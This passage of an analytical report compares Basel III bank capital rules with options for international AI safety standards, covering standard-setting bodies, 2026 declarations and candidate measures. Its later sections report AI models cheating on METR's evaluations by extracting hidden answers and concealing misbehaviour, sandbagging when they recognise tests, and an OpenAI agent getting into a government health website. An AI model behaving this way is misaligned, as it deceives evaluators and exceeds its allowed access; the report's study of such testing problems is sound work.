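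Trading risk is different because banks could still use approved models for it. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) objects that the proposal leaves out the floor and also turns the standard method into a ceiling. If the standard method produces a trading requirement of 100, a bank whose models produce 60 would hold 60, and one whose models produce 120 would hold only 100. Barr counts more than 20 material departures below Basel III. For example, Basel III reserves a lower charge for simple, transparent securitisations, and the proposal would extend it to all securitisations.

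The effect on total capital looks different again. The table gives the staff's estimates for the largest banks' common equity requirement. The surcharge is extra capital required of banks whose failure would do the most damage. In the stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each bank would lose in an imagined recession and uses the result to set a further buffer.

| Change | Effect on requirement |
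|---|---|
| New Basel III rules | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge | −3.8% |
| Changes to the stress test | −2.4% |
| Total | −4.8% |

The part that implements Basel III raises requirements slightly. The reduction comes from the surcharge, which the United States had set higher than Basel requires, and from a stress test that Basel doesn't require. Much of the reduction therefore undoes what the United States had added to the Basel standard. It still makes banks weaker if those additions were useful, and Barr thinks they were. Including an earlier change to the leverage ratio, he estimates that tier 1 requirements for the eight most important banks fall by 6 percent, or $60 billion.

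The new rules would also exempt banks of SVB's size, repeating an exemption that mattered in 2023. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that they would be mandatory from about $700 billion of assets, up from $100 billion in a 2023 proposal. A companion proposal would end another exemption that mattered in 2023 by requiring banks with more than $100 billion of assets to count unrealised losses on bonds they might sell. That requirement would be phased in over five years.

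The agencies' reasoning may matter more to other countries than the percentages. According to the law firm Debevoise (2026), the agencies would "only adopt treatments consistent with the Basel standards when they would improve" the American rules. Under this approach, the United States would treat the standards as optional, even though it has promised to adopt them.

None of the March proposals was final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finish the Basel rules before the end of the year, according to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). In November the Federal Reserve asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit that accuses Bowman of secretly meeting bank chiefs about the rules. It argued that the rules were still pending, according to Perera's *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias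 Suit Is Premature* (2026). Regulators had already finished changing the leverage ratio in November 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to its stress test on 30 September.

### How Europe, Britain and Switzerland responded

The EU has twice postponed Basel III's trading-risk rules while it waited for other countries, but it has applied the rest of Basel III since January 2025. When the EU announced the second delay in 2025, its financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, promised that it "shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom", according to EUbusiness' *Basel III market risk prudential requirements postponed*.

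The Commission then ran out of legal power to delay the rules, so on 4 June 2026 it chose to offset their effect instead. According to the bank lobby AFME (2026), the rules would apply from 1 January 2027, but until the end of 2029 a multiplier would cancel any increase in capital they caused. The Standard's *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* less exactly calls this a further delay. The arrangement resembles mock compliance, because the rules take effect without raising capital, but the Commission did it openly and set an end date.

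The European Parliament and the member governments had three months to object and could extend that by another three, so the period would end in early December at the latest (The Brussels Times, *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*). Permanent changes were still not ready on 3 December, when *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported what the Commission was likely to include.

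In December 2025 the Bank of England cut its benchmark for tier 1 capital across the banking system from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The Economist calls this the overall capital requirement, but it is not a minimum for each bank, and 13 percent is still far above the Basel minimum. Britain published its final Basel III rules in January 2026 and delayed only the use of internal models for trading risk, until January 2028. Forvis Mazars reports an official estimate that the rules will raise large banks' tier 1 requirements by less than 1 percent. Britain has therefore become less strict but stayed close to the Basel standard.

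Switzerland moved towards stricter rules instead. It has applied the whole package since January 2025, and in April 2026 its government confirmed plans that would raise UBS's capital requirement by some $20 billion. Switzerland faces competitive pressure too, and UBS has repeatedly denied rumours that it would move to New York. But since Credit Suisse collapsed, UBS is the only giant Swiss bank left, and its balance sheet is larger than the Swiss economy, so the government would lose more if UBS failed than it could gain by making the bank more competitive.

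### Is the regime unravelling?

The Economist thinks it may be. When one country cuts its requirements, banks elsewhere can argue for a cut too, and the European lobby has already asked for a reduction of about 2.3 percentage points, which would free €281 billion of capital. This is the competition problem from the first section, and here the largest player is loosening first. Barr warns of the same "race to the bottom" and expects other countries to copy the American rejection of the floor. *Courting Crisis*, by the law professor Kress and two economists, also argues that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest American banks.

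The opposite view is that the regime tolerates some departures and keeps most of its content. Large members have departed from Basel standards before. The United States never applied Basel II to most of its banks, and the EU kept its exemption for derivatives after its poor grade in 2014, but neither left the Committee or gave up the rest of the rules. When the Federal Reserve published its proposals, its chair, Jerome Powell, presented them as helping to fulfil the American commitment to Basel III (Federal Reserve, 2026). Aiken and colleagues calculate that large American banks have more than doubled their capital since the financial crisis. After a cut of the full 4.8 percent, those banks would still have at least 1.9 times what they had before.

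The Committee's overseers also sounded confident. Ten days before the American proposals, they announced that about 75 percent of members had implemented the outstanding reforms or soon would, and that the others planned to. But this figure measures only adoption. It counts the United States as one jurisdiction among many, although the eight largest American banks hold around 60 percent of the country's banking assets, according to a June 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements. A country can also be counted as having implemented a rule even if it has cancelled the rule's effect on capital.

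As of December 2026, the evidence fits a weakened standard better than a collapsing one. No member has proposed abandoning the definition of capital, the 8 percent minimum or the liquidity rules. The damage is mainly to the rules on trading risk, where banks from different countries compete most directly for the same business and complicated models make national rules hardest to compare.

The Committee can do little about a departure by its most powerful member except publish an assessment and keep the other members from following. The EU's temporary offset has an advantage over the response in the first section's model, where a country that catches its partner cheating loosens its rules for good. The offset matches the partner's advantage, but the full rules return automatically unless somebody acts to stop them. Foreign supervisors also have some influence, since they can require more of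 American banks' local subsidiaries if they no longer trust the American rules. Barr gives this as a reason for the United States to adopt Basel III.

Two later decisions will be better evidence. The first is whether the American cuts outlast the current administration. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, banks want governors appointed by Democrats to vote for the final rules so that a later board will find them harder to reverse. Two of those governors supported the March proposals but reserved judgement on the final text. The second is what the EU does when its multiplier expires at the end of 2029. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported in May that the Commission wanted lasting changes to keep its banks level with American ones, which would make the EU's temporary departure permanent.

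## Who could set international standards for transformative AI

No organisation yet sets international standards for AI the way the Basel Committee does for bank capital. The four candidates are the network of government institutes that test AI models, the formal standards organisations, a self-regulator run by AI companies, and a new institution under the United Nations. Each has something a standard-setter needs, but none has both close knowledge of the most capable models and the power to make developers follow a rule.

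### Institutes that test models but cannot make rules

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the body most like the early Basel Committee. Its members are mostly AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and study their risks. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. China is not a member.

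The institutes employ people who understand frontier models, and they have tested some models together. But most cannot order a developer to do anything. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

The biggest difference from Basel is legal authority. A bank supervisor who agrees to a standard can usually put it into force with powers her agency already holds. The director of an AI safety institute has to persuade a legislature or another agency to act, and developers can ignore the standard until one does.

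The EU is the main exception. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Australia plans to divide the work between two agencies. Its government announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies on 10 November 2026, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The government has not yet published draft legislation or decided which companies the rules would cover. If other members of the network divided the work this way, its experts could write standards that regulators in their own countries could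 enforce. The division might also help the testers, since a company will probably show more to an institute that cannot fine it.

OpenAI wants to build on these institutes. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal the company published on 21 September 2026. The United States would lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, working through CAISI and national industry bodies. OpenAI is particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. The standards could cover how to measure progress towards it, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. They "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to adopt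 them.

OpenAI compares this with aviation and financial stability. The comparison is fair at the international level, because neither ICAO nor the Basel Committee licenses anybody. But no airline or bank can open without a license from a national regulator. Basel Committee members also promise to adopt each standard by a set date and to let others review how they did it. An AI standard without that promise, in countries that don't license developers, would be much weaker than the standards in aviation or banking.

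### ISO and the European standards bodies

ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. American and Chinese experts both take part, which gives the committee an advantage over the network. Its standards also reach small countries. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* describes a centre that Eswatini's standards authority launched in October. The centre plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks.

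Such standards lead a company to assess its risks, assign responsibilities and keep records. They don't limit a model's capabilities, so a company could follow them fully and still release a dangerous model. An ISO standard also typically takes about three years to write, and developers replace their best models several times in that period.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been slow too. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act. These standards are voluntary, but they carry legal weight because a company that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The committees missed their April 2025 deadline, and lawmakers have since postponed the rules that the standards support. Those rules mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

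The Commission took a faster route for general-purpose models by having independent experts draft a code of practice, which they finished in July 2025 after about ten months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but Meta still has to show in some other way that it complies with the law behind it. This is probably the closest AI regulation has come to the way bank regulators work, though it covers only one jurisdiction.

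### A body run by the companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He expected the industry to provide most of the funding, because the work requires highly paid staff and a lot of computing power.

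OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that it would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require. The working group is still debating whether the body should also test models itself. Some members want it to because they think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

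Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. In July, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, said that industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA. But a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026). The White House told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first.

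Without government involvement, the plan lacks most of what makes FINRA work. American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and a federal agency approves most of its rules. A developer could stay out of the new body or leave it, and the companies have not set out any enforcement powers (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The nuclear industry's self-regulator, INPO, shows what companies can achieve by inspecting one another, but it could not get the Peach Bottom plant to change until a government agency had shut the plant down.

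The three founders would also write rules for their competitors. 李 reports that the authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, and that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round. Critics fear that the authority could become a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them, and has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

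On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press (2026) describes it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Unlike other agreements, it includes Meta.

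### A new institution under the UN

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. The first signatories were the EU and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

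The signatories want mandatory testing before release and outside evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider an international institution that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Its role would be much broader than that of the Basel Committee, which has no comparable emergency function.

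The United States has rejected the idea. At the Security Council that month, its representative opposed global governance of AI, while China's representative called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said in November that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

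Countries that want a role for the UN also disagree about what it should do. On 24 November a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution supporting two existing UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a "Global Dialogue" on how to govern it. The draft also called for wider access to the technology and for preventing a few companies and states from monopolising it. Seventy-nine countries, including China, India and Brazil, voted in favour and 57 voted against. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47. Two months earlier the EU had endorsed the Nordic call for an international institution, but it objected to this text. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

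Even a large majority in the UN General Assembly would not bind any state, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China each have a veto. A new agency would probably need a treaty, which takes time. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it did not come into existence until July 1957, even though both superpowers were in favour.

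| Candidate | Members | Expertise | Authority over developers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Ten founders including the United States and the EU, but not China | Strong on testing | Little outside the EU | Potentially quick, since the group is small and informal |
| ISO/IEC and European bodies | National standards institutes, with the United States and China both in ISO/IEC | Strong on management and engineering | None unless a law refers to the standard | About three years for a standard |
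| Company-run authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Very strong, because they build the models | Only what companies accept | Launch planned within months |
| New UN institution | Potentially every country | A scientific panel exists, but testers would have to come from elsewhere | Whatever governments grant it | Probably years |

Regulators could combine these bodies. In the ICH, drug companies help write guidelines, but only the regulators sign them. For AI, the companies' experts could draft tests with the network's staff, officials could make the final decision, and the settled methods could then go to ISO. This would use the companies' knowledge without letting them approve their own rules. The officials would still need the power to apply what they sign, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has not given anyone that power.

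### The Paris Declaration

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government published the full text of the declaration as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

It contains three sets of commitments. First, the signatories agree to develop a common framework, with shared technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They name the network of institutes as a body that can help make test results comparable, and they agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

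The second set concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

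Third, the signatories promise to share information about serious incidents and to work towards classifying them in the same way. Governments will also provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, because a company can carry it out without waiting for a government. But the declaration names nobody to check that the company has done so. The signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. That promise could require far more in Europe than in a country whose authorities have set no such standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth, and that it contains no shared limits on risk.

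Accounts differ on who signed. Stanciuc lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but has only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists the leaders of those three countries as participants in the meeting but not as signatories, so the Dutch list may include everyone who attended.

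Of the six countries on the shorter list, all but France had already signed the Nordic call, so the main advance in Paris was that companies signed alongside governments. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but did not sign for the United States. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the text remains open to others and that it's unclear how anyone will enforce it.

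| Text or plan (2026) | Behind it | Absent or opposed | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's call for technical standards, 21 September | OpenAI | It is one company's proposal, and China is not among the countries whose institutes it would build on | Nothing |
| Call for Control, 21 September | 21 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India | Nothing |
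| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, reported 24 September | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Governments, and probably Meta at first | Nothing yet |
| US-China dialogue, announced 25 September | United States, China | Every other country | A political promise to talk and report incidents |
| White House accord, 29 September | Trump and six American companies | Microsoft, foreign companies and governments | Nothing in law |
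| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Six or nine countries, nine or ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Nothing in law |
| UN draft resolution, 24 November | 79 countries, including China, India and Brazil | 57 countries voted against, after American and EU objections | Nothing, even if the Assembly adopts it |

### A club with both the United States and China

The Basel accord began when two countries went ahead without the rest. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so two governments could again cover most of the activity. An agreement between them would also remove the main excuse for lax rules, which is that the rival would otherwise pull ahead.

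*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September. They then announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other of incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), match closely, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

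Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never take major military actions on its own (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Without a text, nobody can later show that either side broke the agreement.

The United States and China are also much further apart than the United States and Britain were in 1987. British and American regulators already weighted bank assets in similar ways, and neither feared that the other's banks would help it win a war. The United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Senior politicians, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, are leading the talks, whereas career specialists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve worked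 out the 1987 deal.

A joint capability limit is therefore unlikely soon, but governments could start by agreeing who is responsible for what, as the Basel Committee did. Its first agreement, which came before its capital standards, settled which supervisor was responsible for a bank's foreign offices. AI also raises questions of responsibility across borders. Piper Alderman reports that after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, the government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate. Without having to slow their companies down, the United States and China could agree who investigates when a model from one country causes harm in the other, and how quickly the developer's government must pass on what it knows.

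### Allies first

A group of allies would find it easier to share test results and would worry less about espionage. The United States showed that it will join such groups when it signed a declaration with nine partners on 15 November on protecting AI supply chains (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Six of the nine (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) also have institutes that OpenAI proposes to build on. The signatories agreed to set up working groups on topics such as security and AI adoption, and could add one on standards for models.

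A standard that leaves out China would reduce risk less than one that includes it. Suppose, hypothetically, that five companies can build dangerous models, three of them American and two Chinese. Each has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 23 percent. If a standard cuts a company's chance to 1 percent, applying it to all five would lower the total to about 5 percent, while applying it only to the three American companies would lower it to about 12 percent. If only countries that host none of the five adopted the standard, the total would stay at 23 percent, unless those countries could impose conditions on foreign developers.

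A partial agreement is plainly less useful without China, but saying that it would do more harm than good is a much stronger claim. Opponents of an allied standard expect Chinese companies to use American caution to catch up, and to take more risks as they do. In this example, the added risk would outweigh the standard's benefits only if each Chinese company's chance of a disaster more than doubled, to nearly 11 percent. That could happen in a close race.

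An allied group could also make a later agreement with China harder to reach. In 1987 Japan joined on terms it had helped to negotiate, and its banks badly needed access to New York and London. Chinese developers depend less on Western customers, and their government would probably see a finished Western standard as an attempt to hold them back. The allies could reduce this risk by inviting Chinese experts to comment on drafts before settling any terms.

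### Universal membership

Countries that build no frontier models still use them and suffer when they go wrong, which is the best argument for giving every country a say in setting standards. Broad membership would also answer a Chinese complaint. CNews quotes China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, as saying that some major powers want to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Even a good standard would be open to that charge if only the leading countries wrote it.

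The November vote shows how hard it would be for a universal body to set standards. Delegates argued about technology sharing and the UN's role as much as about safety, and the body would probably have to settle such disputes before it could agree on a test. Governments could instead have the UN's scientific panel give every country the same account of the risks, while a smaller group writes the standards and admits any country ready to apply them.

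### A mandate from the G20

Britain wants to work through the G20, which includes the United States and China but not every country. Britain will lead the group in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the leaders' summit that November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles: humans should stay in control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit.

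He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world could not wait for the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. IBTimes UK reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was expected to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. The first draft matters a great deal if Lall is right that whoever arrived early gained influence over Basel II.

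Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico, compares the plan with the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. One official described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", but the compact would still need American and Chinese approval. Mint cites a Fox News report that Trump told Xi he wanted regulations, so Trump may object less to rules he negotiates with other leaders than to rules from an international agency.

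The comparison with 2008 is imperfect because when G20 leaders demanded stronger bank rules, the Basel Committee had existed for more than thirty years and its members knew how to write them. Leaders in Manchester would have no such body to instruct unless they choose one beforehand. The network of institutes is the obvious candidate, but China would have to join it or work alongside it, and most members would need a domestic regulator that could turn the network's standards into rules.

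## What an AI safety standard would measure

Like a bank's capital ratio, the measure used in an AI safety standard should be observable, comparable, hard to manipulate and tied to the harm the standard is meant to prevent. The five main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, tests of what the model can do, the safeguards around it, the developer's procedures for managing risk, and reports of incidents.

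### Five candidates

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws use it to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips roughly a month. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure from January 2027. Both states impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

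Compute is fairly easy to observe, because a developer has to buy or rent chips and pay for electricity. But it is only loosely related to the harm. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with far less compute. A finished model may also do better if it reasons for longer. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent on a set of puzzle games, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, even though its training compute and the software around it stayed the same.

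Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, measure potential harm more directly. A regulator could choose a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and impose extra duties on the developer of any model that scores above a threshold. None of the three laws sets such a threshold. California tells large developers to define their own, so two companies can set different ones. Evaluations also cover only the dangers that testers thought of, and users may later get more out of a model than the testers did.

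A standard could instead require safeguards, such as filters against harmful requests, security against theft, and containment, which limits the systems a model can reach. An inspector can easily see whether a safeguard exists, but not how well it works. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that two models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, so a developer that tested only in English would overstate its protection. Containment can also fail, as it did when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can remove many of its safeguards.

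Risk-management procedures are probably the easiest to agree on. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes standards bodies as moving from terminology to management processes, and says measurement and testing need more work. Auditors can check whether a company has a risk register and a safety committee, but will find it harder to tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release. A standard for these procedures would therefore be especially open to mock compliance.

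Incident reports record real events. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. However, a developer can report only what it notices, so a company that monitors its models carefully may look worse than one that doesn't.

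A fall in incidents can be ambiguous too. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

| Measure | Observable | Comparable | Hard to manipulate | Tied to the harm |
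|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Largely, from records of chips and electricity | Fairly, once regulators agree what to count | Partly, since distillation gets around it | Loosely |
| Capability evaluations | Only with access to the model | Poorly, unless testers use the same method | No, developers can train for known tests | Closely, for the dangers tested |
| Safeguards and containment | Their presence is, their strength is not | Varies with the language and the attack | Partly, developers can prepare for known attacks | Closely, if they work |
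| Risk-management procedures | Yes, from documents and interviews | Fairly | No, a company can adopt them on paper | Loosely |
| Incident reports | Only what the developer detects and discloses | Only with shared definitions | No, a company can look less hard | Closely, but after the event |

Since none of the five measures passes every test, regulators would do better to use each for a different purpose. They could use compute to determine which developers the standard covers, and capability evaluations to determine how strict those developers' safeguards must be. Incident reports would help show whether the safeguards work. Capability evaluations are the weak point, because their results depend heavily on how they are run.

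### One model, several scores

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

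| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Cheating can reasonably be counted as failure, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task, or as success, because finding a hidden answer takes skill that could itself be dangerous. Discarding the attempts avoids this choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If a standard imposed extra duties at 40 hours, the model would fall below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and above it under the other two rules.

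METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test results that OpenAI had supplied. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

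Astra's scores show that the software around a model, called a harness, can matter just as much. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A second harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the first harness and 99.9 percent with the second. It scored 96.7 percent with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

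People can easily compare the wrong figures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including TNW's own, compared that figure with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness.

ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies' models. The higher score usually matters more for safety, since someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the setup that gets the most out of it. A safety standard could therefore fix how testers score the answers, require them to use the best setup they can find, and leave a margin below the danger threshold in case someone later finds a better one.

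Banks also disagree when they estimate the risk of the same borrowers, but by much less. In the Basel Committee's 2013 study, such differences could make one bank's capital ratio about 1.5 times another's, whereas METR's highest estimate is about 24 times its lowest. The comparison is rough, because one is a ratio for a whole bank and the other a length of time. The banks also largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rank among models depends on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts it behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

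### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model may change its behaviour during a test even if nobody programmed it to. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites earlier research in which models deliberately did worse on evaluations they recognised, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that did this could score below a danger threshold despite being capable of crossing it.

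A test can also make a model look less safe than it is. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which several AI safety institutes asked a model to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a social security number. The model did so, but called the task an exercise and warned that people should use such simulations responsibly. If it would have refused a real request, the test understated its safety. The researchers counted at least two cases in English in which one model seemed to realise it was in a simulation, and at least five for another.

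Evaluators cannot yet correct for models behaving differently when they notice they are being tested. In July 2026 the institutes' international network, NAAIMES, published guidance on testing. *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to report any case in which a model says it is being tested. But a model may notice without saying so, and the guidance calls measuring this an open research problem. Until researchers solve it, a poor score on a dangerous task is weak evidence that a model is safe.

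### What the institutes learned by testing together

The network ran its first joint exercise in November 2024 and a second in February 2025, according to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. A third followed in July 2025. All three were meant mainly to improve testing methods.

The second exercise tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were as safe in other languages as in English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Singapore's institute ran the models in ten languages. Another AI model judged the answers, and people at the institutes checked its judgements.

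Results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks. Vij and colleagues concluded that an AI judge was promising but still needed human oversight. Human annotators, though, sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

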